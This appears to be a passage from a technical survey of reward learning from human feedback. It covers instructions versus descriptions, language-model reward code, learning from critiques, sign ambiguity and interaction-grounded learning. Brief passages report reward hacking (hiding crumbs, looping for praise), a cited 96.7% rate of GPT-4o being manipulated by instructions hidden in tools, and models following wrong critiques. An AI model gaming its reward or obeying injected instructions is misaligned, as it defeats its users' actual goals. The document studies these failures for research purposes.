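Suppose an instruction earns the tourist 2 points in the visible patch and an average of 0 in later ones, while a description earns 1 point in every patch. The instruction is twice as good as the description if the tourist visits one patch, equally good if they visit two, and half as good if they visit four (2 points against 4). In the researchers' simulations of all 84 possible starting patches, a guide who could choose either kind of remark used only descriptions when the tourist had more than two patches to visit.

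Real people made a similar choice. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing remarks from menus. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to visit others. All but three participants used both instructions and descriptions.

An instruction therefore suggests to a learner that the guide was thinking mainly about the present situation, while a description suggests that the lesson should apply more widely. Sumers and colleagues tested a listener that estimates the guide's horizon along with the value of each feature. Using the participants' remarks, it earned an average of 0.94 points in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the remarks literally. It also did slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), probably because people didn't choose their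 remarks exactly as the theory predicts.

Reading too much into an instruction can be worse than taking it literally. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a guide gave advice with only the visible patch in mind, but the listener assumed it was meant for many patches. The listener generalized too far and got less reward than one that took the advice literally. A robot would make the same kind of mistake if its owner told it to "use the blue cloth" because the others were in the wash, and it concluded that the owner likes blue.

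The participants were also more honest than the theory predicted. A guide who cares only about the tourist's score should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1, to make sure the tourist picks a spotted mushroom. People regularly chose the true description even when the false one would have earned the tourist more. This honesty helps learners, who can draw firmer conclusions from a description if they can rely on it being true.

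Teachers can also combine instructions with evaluations. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues simulated teachers guiding an agent to a goal while keeping it out of forbidden rooms. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

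### Learning to follow advice, then to do without it

Sumers and colleagues gave their learners the meanings of the words in advance. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) instead had agents learn what advice means by practising with it. Some of the advice was short phrases, such as "open the blue door", and the rest was simpler, such as a compass direction or a point on the map to head for.

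Training begins with easy tasks in which the agent is rewarded for following the advice. This works for simple advice, because an agent soon learns what "left" means if it is rewarded for going left. Learning is much slower for advice such as a distant point to walk to, because the agent rarely gets there by accident.

The researchers therefore use simple advice to teach harder advice. A coach guides the agent through a task with directions it already understands, and the recording of each step also includes the harder advice that would have fitted. A second policy then learns to produce the same actions from the harder advice alone. Similarly, someone who already knows "left" and "right" can learn what "go to the pantry" means by following directions there.

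The coach then talks the agent through the tasks it is meant to learn, and a final policy learns to copy the resulting behaviour without seeing the advice. This last step is behavioural cloning, with what the agent did while following advice serving as the demonstrations. The coach never has to perform the task, which matters when a person can't easily control the agent's body, as with the simulated four-legged "ant" in one of the experiments.

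Watkins and colleagues measured the teacher's effort by counting each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit. In a simple maze, the best kind of advice required about an eighth as many units as demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as ordinary reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the units used to teach the agent what the advice means, and the savings from advice made up for that initial teaching after four new mazes. Counting units this way somewhat understates the effort of giving advice, because choosing a good point for the agent to head for may take more thought than giving a reward.

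Watkins and colleagues also tried the method with human coaches, all from their own university. Thirty minutes of coaching got the ant about as far as an automatic reward that delivered some 3,000 more units of feedback. In a grid world where demonstrations were easy to give, coaching did slightly worse than demonstrations on average. Each condition had only two or three runs, and the researchers call these results suggestive.

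The method depends on the agent understanding the advice correctly. An agent that always hears "open the door" when standing in front of a door can learn to open any door it sees and ignore the words, just as the coffee robot could learn to reach beside the bowl. When agents misunderstood some of the advice, the final policy sometimes stopped improving before it could do the task reliably. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually achieved near-perfect results in the ant mazes, but only after a million rewards.

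### Turning a request into a reward function

Large language models have made much of this groundwork unnecessary. They have already learned from large amounts of text that "purple" and "violet" are similar and that the sun rises in the east. They can also write code, including reward functions.

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used this ability to control simulated robots by conversation. One language model turns the user's request into a detailed description of the movement by filling in a template with the position of each body part. A second model translates the description into reward code. A motion controller then searches for actions that earn a high reward, and keeps revising its plan as the robot moves.

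Suppose a user asks a four-legged robot to lift its front paw, and the code sets a target height of 0.3 metres with a weight of 10:

reward = −10 × |height of paw − 0.3|

The reward is −2 when the paw is at 0.1 metres and reaches its maximum of 0 at 0.3 metres. If the user says "lift it even higher", the model might raise the target to 0.4 metres. The reward at 0.3 metres then drops to −1, so the controller lifts the paw further. The user has corrected the goal without needing to know about motors or code.

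The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, including an instruction to face the sunrise. A system that strung together ready-made skills reliably handled 50%. Without the written description of the movement, the model often wrote a reward for an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the robot's hand to the handle. Yu and colleagues also taught the robot to moonwalk in four spoken steps, watching what it did after each one and asking for a change.

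Later systems let the language model test its own reward code. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka starts with a task description and the simulator's source code. It writes several reward functions, trains agents with them, and uses a written summary of the training results to improve the code. Its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Another system, Text2Reward, also revises its code in response to comments from people.

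Testing rewards this way takes a great deal of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that each revision by the language model requires full training runs, with thousands of updates to the agent. In its own alternative, the model rewrites the robot's control program directly after a single attempt. This is quicker and uses less computation, but it performs less well on tasks that benefit from long training.

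Translating a request into code doesn't remove the original difficulty with written rewards. If a language model turns "clean the table" into a count of visible crumbs, the robot can still hide them under a newspaper. The user can object more easily, but only to faults they notice.

### Learning from critiques

Language models can be learners as well as translators. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning that gives one score for each complete answer. If the answer to a logic puzzle is wrong, the score doesn't show which step caused the error.

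*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written judgement they keep. Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B because A covers an unusual case that B forgets. A method that trains on the whole comment keeps this reason. If a method records only the preference, the model might instead infer that the person likes longer answers. Scores for each step of a solution fall between the two, because they drop the reasons but show where the mistake is. They train models substantially better than scores for the final answer alone.

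A model can often use a critique to fix its answer, but users would rather have a good answer the first time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, looked for ways to use critiques in training to improve a model's first answers. When they simply rewarded a model across two attempts, with a critique in between, its second attempts improved, but on most tasks its first attempts were hardly better than with ordinary training.

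The first solution is for the model to learn from its own corrected answers. It answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the better second answers more likely as responses to the original question, without the critique. The method weights each second answer by its score minus the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right and all the second ones are, each second answer is 0.75 above that average. The model would learn nothing if the second answers were compared only with one another, because they all have the same score.

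The second solution trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that solves 5.8% of puzzles succeeds only about once in 17 attempts, and it learns little from the other 16 if it is rewarded only for success. Predicting critiques lets it learn from those failures too, because each critique can identify a different mistake.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, with no critique available. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The figures for the two maths tests come from one of two sets of training problems.

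| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from corrected answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains on puzzles were very large. In some cases a critique broke the model's bad habit, such as declaring every problem impossible. The gains were much smaller on the maths tests, where the problems differed more from those in training. Short stories, scored out of 10 by another model, averaged 8.80 when the model learned from corrected answers, compared with 6.83 when it learned from rewards alone.

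To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from corrected answers then worked less well, so the model was using the explanations. But the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may depend on having a much more capable teacher. The experiments also don't show how well the methods would work with feedback from people, whose comments are shorter and less consistent.

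Other methods don't use a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on answers and the comments they received, so that it learns what kind of answer goes with what kind of comment. A user can then ask for an answer that would receive a particular comment, such as praise for being accurate and brief. Similarly, operators of the robot model π0.7 can request a fast attempt with quality 5 and no mistakes.

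Methods that learn from a user's next message also work without separate scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model that used complaints to identify which words of its answer were at fault. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, this training increases the user's hidden reward even though the model never estimates it. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping assistants, but adds a generated explanation of the customer's reaction.

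A model can also supply its own critiques. In Constitutional AI, it judges its answers against a written list of principles, and the answers that comply become training data. Self-criticism takes few resources, but Tayal and colleagues note that a model tends to miss the same mistakes when checking an answer as when writing one. Separately trained critics consistently do better, as do critiques based on an outside check, such as running code to see whether it works.

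### Vague, sarcastic and contradictory remarks

Some goals are hard to put into words. Yu and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to "walk gracefully". A language model can write reward code for this, but the user may not be able to say what is wrong with the result. They suggest showing the robot a video instead, which would bring back the problem of working out which features of a demonstration matter.

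Sarcasm reverses the meaning of a remark without changing its words. If a robot drops a plate and its owner says "great job", software that scores individual words will rate the remark as positive, and the literal learner will conclude that dropping plates is good. The pragmatic learner would make the same mistake, because its extra rules apply only to neutral remarks and to features the teacher leaves out. A language model whose input mentions the broken plate is more likely to detect the sarcasm, but it must already have learned that people dislike broken plates. It would have less evidence of sarcasm if the owner said "great job" about something that only some people dislike, such as rearranged bookshelves.

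A less obvious problem with the regression used by Sumers and colleagues is that every remark makes the learner more certain, even one that contradicts an earlier remark. Suppose a teacher says "yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16, and later "yellow is good", with a sentiment of +16. The estimate for yellow is then 0, and its standard deviation has fallen from 5 at the start to 0.7 after the first remark and 0.5 after the second. The learner is confident that the teacher doesn't care about yellow, although the teacher has expressed two strong opinions about it. The teacher may have changed their mind, or meant yellow circles the first time and yellow squares the second.

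A different weakness of language models is that they may accept criticism too readily. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to act on critiques can learn to follow even wrong ones. Other people can exploit this too. In one test that Tayal and colleagues cite, instructions hidden in the tools used by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, manipulated it 96.7% of the time. A learner that takes lessons from text therefore needs a way to tell whether the text comes from its teacher.

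One cautious response to a doubtful remark is to learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues built a system that separates the lessons in a user's message and makes no update from parts that are ambiguous or conflict with the original request. This prevents some mistakes but discards the information that the user was unhappy about something. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when a robot's teachers disagree about how it should behave, it could instead ask the people involved to clarify or settle the matter.

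## Why good and bad cannot simply be read off the signal

A learner can misread a person's reaction in several ways. It can mistake the cause, as when someone grimaces at their phone and a robot thinks they are grimacing at the broccoli. It can take disapproval for approval. It can also misjudge which reactions are neutral, and take "fine" as praise from a teacher who says it politely when disappointed. A robot that asks for clarification still has to interpret the answer, and a nod is little help if the robot doesn't know whether nodding means yes or no.

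More data will often show what a reaction is about. But a goal and its exact opposite can sometimes predict the same signals equally well, and then no amount of data will show which is right. This is called sign ambiguity.

### Three people who always choose tea

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl always choose tea over coffee. Anna likes tea and picks what she likes. Ben prefers coffee but always picks the drink he likes least. Carl has no preference and follows a rule of choosing tea. A robot that has only watched them choose can't tell their preferences apart, although it should bring Anna tea and Ben coffee.

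Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's wishes into behaviour and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function can fit that policy, because the observer can pair it with a planner like Carl's, which ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

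Anna has reward R and planner p. Ben has reward −R and planner −p, which reverses every reward before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so Ben does exactly what Anna does.

The same thing happens with people who are less consistent. In the formula for the detour around the flowerbed, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × reward), so the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. Suppose tea is worth 2 to Anna, coffee is worth 0, and β is 1. She then chooses tea about 88% of the time. If tea is worth −2 to Ben, coffee is worth 0, and his β is −1, the product for tea is still 2, and he also chooses tea about 88% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning normally avoids this problem by assuming that β isn't negative, meaning that people tend to choose what they want.

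A robot unsure whether someone avoids a flowerbed because of its flowers or its shade could watch them in another garden. Watching Anna and Ben in more cafés wouldn't help, because they would order the same drinks as each other in every one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so further watching would add no information.

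### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Ben's description seems a far-fetched explanation for why someone orders tea, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the right description is also the simplest. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Turning Anna's description into Ben's takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long, and simplicity gives little reason to prefer Anna's.

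Some wrong descriptions may be simpler than the right one. In one, the person has no preferences and a planner that always produces the observed policy. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. Both are only slightly longer than the policy itself. No description that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function has to produce that policy.

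The right description also has to identify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to include that difference. It would also have to include answers to questions people disagree about, such as which choices are rational.

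Armstrong and Mindermann offer these as reasons to think the right description is longer, not as a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right description is a single character. The result about opposite goals is more secure, since it only requires a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

A robot can't fully protect itself by hedging either. If it doesn't know whether it is serving Anna or Ben, either drink could be the wrong one and lose 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1 point, whichever person it is serving. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that an agent with no information about the reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

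Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend similar caution whenever several reward functions fit the evidence. The learner chooses whatever does best under the least favourable of them. This is sensible when the candidates mostly agree, but when they are exact opposites it leaves the robot choosing at random.

### Weak assumptions about people

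People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and they often agree. They face the same ambiguity as any other observer, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few weak ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

One candidate assumption is that β is positive. This rules out Ben and still allows for many random mistakes, but it handles systematic ones less well. If someone sincerely wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, a learner that assumes a positive β will conclude that they want to smoke. A method that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising starts by assuming that mistakes are random, then adapts its model of the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

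*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a different weak assumption, that people do better at what they are paying attention to, so it gives each feature of a task its own β. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may let it tilt because they don't mind, or because they are watching the table edge. The robot asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to particular features, and then assumes a high β for those features and a low one for the rest.

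A learner with several teachers can compare them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies judges who compare pairs of robot behaviours, where some judges consistently prefer the worse one. The method learns a single reward function and a trust value for each judge, which replaces β. A judge with negative trust is still useful, because the method can reverse their answers. The paper proves that, if the judges' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the reward function except for an added constant and its overall sign. The sign remains undetermined because flipping the signs of the reward function and every trust value together leaves all the predictions unchanged.

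The method chooses the sign by majority. The reward function starts at zero and the method trusts all judges equally at first, so the first update works like a vote. The method then gives more trust to judges who agree with the result and less to the others, which strengthens the original direction. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one contrary one, but never with one reliable judge and three contrary ones. The starting point also matters. When the reward function began with large random values, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with a reliable majority.

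The majority is a reasonable guide if contrary judges are rare, but not if most people share a bias. If most judges preferred flattering answers from a chatbot, the method could learn to reverse the votes of the few who consistently disliked flattery.

### Knowing the direction but not the reward

Even if an observer knows that people pursue their goals, and how consistently, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole family of reward functions that produce the same behaviour:

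r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The function h can assign any number to each state. For each action, the new reward function adds the discounted h of the next state and subtracts the h of the current state. These changes cancel out along any path, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

Suppose someone gets 10 points for wiping a dirty table and nothing for fetching the cloth, and γ is 0.9. Let h be 10 when they are holding the cloth at a dirty table and 0 otherwise. In the new version, fetching the cloth earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, wiping earns 10 − 10 = 0, and standing around with the cloth loses 1 point. Someone with this reward function would clean the table in exactly the same way, although judging by the rewards, they seem to enjoy fetching cloths and not care about tables.

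A robot that learned the second version would do fine until someone locked the cloth drawer. Then it would keep pulling at the drawer, because it would still get 9 points for each attempt to fetch the cloth, whereas the original reward function would give it nothing for trying.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same setting can't remove this ambiguity, but restricting the reward function can. If reward depends only on the state, and actions change the state in suitable ways, behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant.

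### Buttons without labels

With facial expressions, voices and brain signals too, a learner may be able to tell two reactions apart without knowing which one means approval. Brain-computer interfaces usually solve this with a calibration session, in which the person produces signals with known meanings. Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, shows how a machine can work without one.

A vault opens when someone enters a four-digit code, but the screen has no number keys. The vault colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and the user presses one button if their digit is yellow and another if it is grey. The buttons are unmarked, and each user privately decides which one means yellow. Suppose the user is thinking of 3, and the vault's candidates are 3 and 7.

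| Colour of 3 | Colour of 7 | User presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Grey | Left |
| Grey | Yellow | Right |
| Yellow | Yellow | Left |

After two screens, both digits fit the user's presses. If the digit is 3, the left button means yellow, and if it is 7, the left button means grey. On the third screen both digits are yellow and the user presses left, which shows that left means yellow. The earlier presses then fit only if the digit is 3. The vault has learned the digit and the meaning of the buttons together, by finding the digit that makes the user's presses consistent.

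*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to a robot in a T-shaped corridor. The robot knows that the person wants it to reach one end of the crossbar, but not which end. After each move, the person gives a signal that means "correct" or "incorrect", and the robot doesn't know which signal is which. If it only moves left and right along the crossbar, two opposite interpretations fit the signals equally well. Moving up and down the stem reveals what the signals mean, because going up is correct whichever end is the goal, but it doesn't reveal which end that is, so the robot has to make both kinds of move.

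They tested the method on recorded brain signals from people who had watched a device make correct and incorrect moves. The program had to work out which of 25 squares on a grid was the goal. It always identified its first goal correctly. Programs that learned only during an initial calibration period did so in only 23–76% of runs, depending on signal quality and calibration length. With the clearest signals, the new method completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps.

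This depends on having a suitable list of possible goals. If every goal on the list had a counterpart for which the good and bad moves were swapped, the robot would never find a place like the stem of the T, where the same move is good for every possible goal. The recordings also couldn't show whether people would change their signals if the robot seemed to misunderstand them.

### Learning from unknown reactions

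*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require a list of goals. The learner observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a feedback vector, a set of numbers such as the pixels of an image or the readings from a brain scanner. Each action is either right or wrong, but the learner is never told which. It has to learn a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns the feedback into a guess between 0 and 1 about whether the action was right.

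Looking for the policy and decoder that give the highest decoded reward doesn't work, because the decoder can simply interpret everything as approval. Xie and colleagues therefore measure how much better the policy seems than one known to be bad, such as acting at random. They show that this difference equals

(V(π) − V(bad)) × Δψ

V(π) and V(bad) are how often the two policies are right. Δψ is the decoder's average output after right actions minus its average output after wrong ones, so it is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that is always wrong.

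Suppose a teacher asks for one of ten objects in a language the robot doesn't know. The teacher hums if the robot brings the right object and clicks their tongue if it doesn't. A robot that picks at random gets a hum 10% of the time. If it interprets humming as approval and learns to bring the right objects, its apparent success rate rises from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90 percentage points. If it interprets clicking as approval and learns to bring only wrong objects, the rate rises from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. The correct interpretation produces the larger gain because it starts from a lower success rate, so the robot can compare the gains to tell which sound means approval.

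| | Ten objects | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice is right | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correct interpretation, always right | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |
| Reversed interpretation, always wrong | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |

With two objects, the scores are equal and the robot can't tell approval from disapproval. It would do even worse in a home where most actions are acceptable. If random actions are acceptable 80% of the time, the correct interpretation scores 0.2 and the reversed one scores 0.8, so the robot would learn to do what its owner disapproves of.

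In the main experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. It received an image of a 1 when it was right and an image of a 0 when it was wrong, but was not told what either image meant. After 60,000 examples, it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a similar learner that was told whether each answer was right.

Sorting the feedback images into groups by appearance would also have worked here, but Xie and colleagues prove that it can't work in general. Suppose one teacher shows a 3 for right answers and a random other digit for wrong ones, while another teacher does the same with a 7. If the learner guesses at random among ten answers, it sees every digit equally often from both teachers. To tell the teachers apart, the learner has to notice which digit it can make appear more often by matching its answers to the situation.

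### When the reaction depends on the action or the user

The proof requires feedback that depends only on whether the action was right. That is unrealistic for brain signals. If a screen shows someone a 7, their brain activity reflects the sight of the 7 as well as their opinion of it.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by learning a separate decoder for each action. The method first divides the reactions to an action into two groups, but the data can't show which group is approval, because the learner could receive exactly the same feedback if every right action were wrong and every wrong one right.

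The method then breaks the tie with a policy already known to be good or bad. For example, if a person is thinking of 7, 8 or 9 and the screen shows one of the three at random, the screen should be right about a third of the time. If the decoder counts two thirds of the reactions as approval, it has confused approval with disapproval, and the method swaps the two. In simulated brain scans, this approach identified the number 89% of the time with little noise and 64% with more. The original method did no better than chance.

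Users can also differ in how they react. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to systems that recommend news or images. A click isn't a reliable sign of approval, and the paper cites a study in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In a simulation where half the users meant the opposite of what the other half meant by the same words, the method separated the two groups.

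On real data, a version that distinguished only satisfied from dissatisfied users sometimes learned to provoke obviously negative reactions. People ignore most recommendations, so an angry reaction can be as rare as a delighted one, and a learner that treats rare reactions as success can't tell them apart. Maghakian and colleagues therefore add a third state, indifference. They assume that most randomly chosen items leave users indifferent, and that each user shows satisfaction, dissatisfaction or indifference in the same way whatever the item. Under these assumptions, an indifferent reaction can at most double the probability that the user saw any particular item. If a reaction more than doubles the probability of the item that was shown, the method classifies the user as not indifferent. It then uses reactions that the designer knows to be negative to distinguish dissatisfaction from satisfaction.

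*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) adds a guarantee for learning from users with different habits. Under its assumptions, the gap between the learner's average reward and that of the best available policy shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience.

### Where neutral lies

Comparisons can show that one thing is better than another, but not whether either is good. This matters when an agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, as with the dog that can end its day by going into its house.

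Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 5 steps or wander for 20 steps until time runs out. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Going to the goal returns 10 − 5 = 5 points and wandering returns −20. If the reward for every step is raised by 2 points, going to the goal returns 15 points and wandering returns 20, so the agent should wander. Any increase above about 1.7 points per step makes wandering the better choice.

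Comparing whole attempts can reveal the extra points, which comparing equally long clips can't do. If someone prefers the 5-step success to 20 steps of wandering, that is evidence against adding the 2 points.

Human praise tends to put the neutral point between good and bad in the wrong place for an agent that plans ahead. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reexamined data from 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment.

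Knox and Stone then took models of how 19 of these people gave feedback while training a simulated car to climb a hill, and used them to train new agents that differed only in how much they valued future rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models produced the worst possible performance. The agents Knox and Stone inspected were collecting predicted praise without reaching the top, going round in the same kind of loops that kept the virtual dogs out of the house.

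The original trainers had taught short-sighted agents and might have taught far-sighted ones differently. Knox and Stone checked this with new participants, who taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze. People did adapt, and those teaching the most far-sighted robots mostly gave more punishment than reward. One trainer of a fairly far-sighted robot said only the punishment key had any effect. But far-sighted robots still reached the water less often than short-sighted ones, and about 87% of all trainers gave feedback that let the robot gain more reward than punishment by repeating some loop.

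The remedy was to continue the task after the robot reached its goal, the water. The robot went back to the start and kept collecting rewards. In the example above, an agent that restarts this way can reach the goal four times in 20 steps, earning 4 × 5 = 20 points, while wandering earns −20. With 2 extra points per step, the totals become 60 and 20. Because both options now last 20 steps, the extra points add equally to both, and reaching the goal stays 40 points ahead.

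With this change, robots with discount factors below 1 generally learned well, however far-sighted they were. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward alone. However, mostly positive feedback still caused trouble for agents that could update their plans only for nearby situations, as agents in larger tasks often have to.

### What silence means

A teacher's silence can suggest that a move was right or that it was wrong, depending on how the teacher gives feedback. Suppose right and wrong moves are equally common, and one teacher praises 80% of right moves and says nothing after 90% of wrong ones. A move that this teacher meets with silence has an 18% chance of being right. If a second teacher scolds 80% of wrong moves and says nothing after 90% of right ones, the chance is 82%.

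Some learners ignore silence, but in Knox and Stone's maze it counted as a reward of 0. This can let an agent collect reward without making progress. Suppose a teacher gives 1 point for each correct step and withholds reward otherwise. An agent that steps back and forth then earns an average of 0.5 points per step, which is worth about 50 points with a discount factor of 0.99. If each silence counted as −1 instead, the rewards would cancel out and the loop would be worth almost nothing. But if a teacher speaks only to complain, silence means approval, and counting it as −1 would punish correct steps.

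A learner can work out what a particular teacher's silence means by repeating a move, but only if it already knows from another source whether the move is right.

### Where the sign can come from

Interaction-Grounded Learning determines whether feedback is good or bad from the fact that random behaviour usually fails at the task. A designer can often check this without knowing how the person reacts. It is easy to confirm for naming digits but harder for a household robot.

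An agent can also learn what a signal means from a second signal already known to be good or bad. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) considers a robot that can detect a pointing gesture but doesn't know which action it refers to. The robot also receives rewards or praise that it already understands, so if it turns left after a certain gesture and earns praise, the gesture probably means "left". The agent that learned to read a user's face similarly relied on a button the designers had defined as a penalty.

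Language supplies widely shared assumptions about what counts as good or bad. Treating a neutral remark as praise is a small example, and a language model brings many more. It has learned from many accounts of what people wanted and regretted, including judgements about which actions were mistakes, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. Someone with opposite wishes who always misreported them could write exactly the same sentences. Learning from text therefore depends on assuming that people usually mean what they say about their wishes, which is far easier to defend than a general preference for simple explanations.

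People may be born with some sense of which signals are good and which are bad. Similarly, the designer of Turing's imagined child machine would have built in which signal was a reward and which was a punishment. A designer could also build in the rule that a smile means approval, but people sometimes smile in frustration, and the rule would be wrong in those cases.

How much of this help a learner needs depends on how much it allows people's reactions to vary. If it assumes that everyone reacts to everything in the same way, one reliable fact can settle which reactions mean good and which mean bad. If it has a separate decoder for each of ten actions, it has to settle this ten times. If it also allows for differences between users, it can't use the fact that one user laughs to complain to interpret another user's laughter, unless it has some reason to think the two are alike.

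## Modelling the teacher: helpful, literal and mistaken people

In one day, a person might carry a tray across the living room while their robot watches, say "go round" when it follows with the cups, and switch it off when it heads for the stairs. Even if the robot can tell which signals mean approval, it still has to work out what they imply together. To do that, it needs a teacher model, an assumption about how the person's wishes produce their signals.

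### Every signal as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose one model for all of these signals. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to more reward. A robot can't calculate the reward of a sentence or a press on the off switch, so it also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour.

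| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | That path |
| Comparison | The two clips | The behaviour in that clip |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping here, or carrying on |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Whatever people would have done to leave it that way |

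The last row covers information that nobody meant to give. If a carpet is still pristine even though people could cross it to get through the room, they have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

The formula for the detour around the flowerbed gives the probability of a choice, and β measures how reliably people pick better options. The reward of an option is the reward of the behaviour it stands for.

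To combine signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

P(R | signals) ∝ P(R) × P(signal 1 | R) × P(signal 2 | R) × …

Each kind of signal can have its own β, since a person may choose words more carefully than routes. Multiplying the signals' probabilities assumes that the signals are independent given what the person wants.

Suppose the robot knows that its owner minds exactly one of three things: crossing the rug, passing the vase or passing the cat's basket. All three are equally likely at first. The owner loses 1 point per step and 6 points for doing the thing they mind. A 5-step route leads over the rug and past the vase, but the owner carries the tray around both in 8 steps. With β = 1, the probability of this detour is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95, if the owner minds the rug or the vase, and about 0.05 if they mind the basket. After seeing the detour, the robot gives the rug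 and the vase a probability of about 49% each.

Later the robot sets off on a different 5-step route, over the rug and past the basket, and the owner says "go round". Saying nothing would have let the robot carry on. "Go round" stands for an 8-step detour, so the probabilities of the owner saying it are again 0.95 and 0.05, but this time the higher one applies if the owner wants the robot to avoid the rug or the basket. On its own, this correction would give the rug and the basket a probability of 49% each.

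| What the owner minds | Probability of the demonstration | Probability of the correction | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.95 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Vase | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Basket | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5% |

The robot can now be fairly confident that it may walk past the vase where there is no rug, although nobody has told it so.

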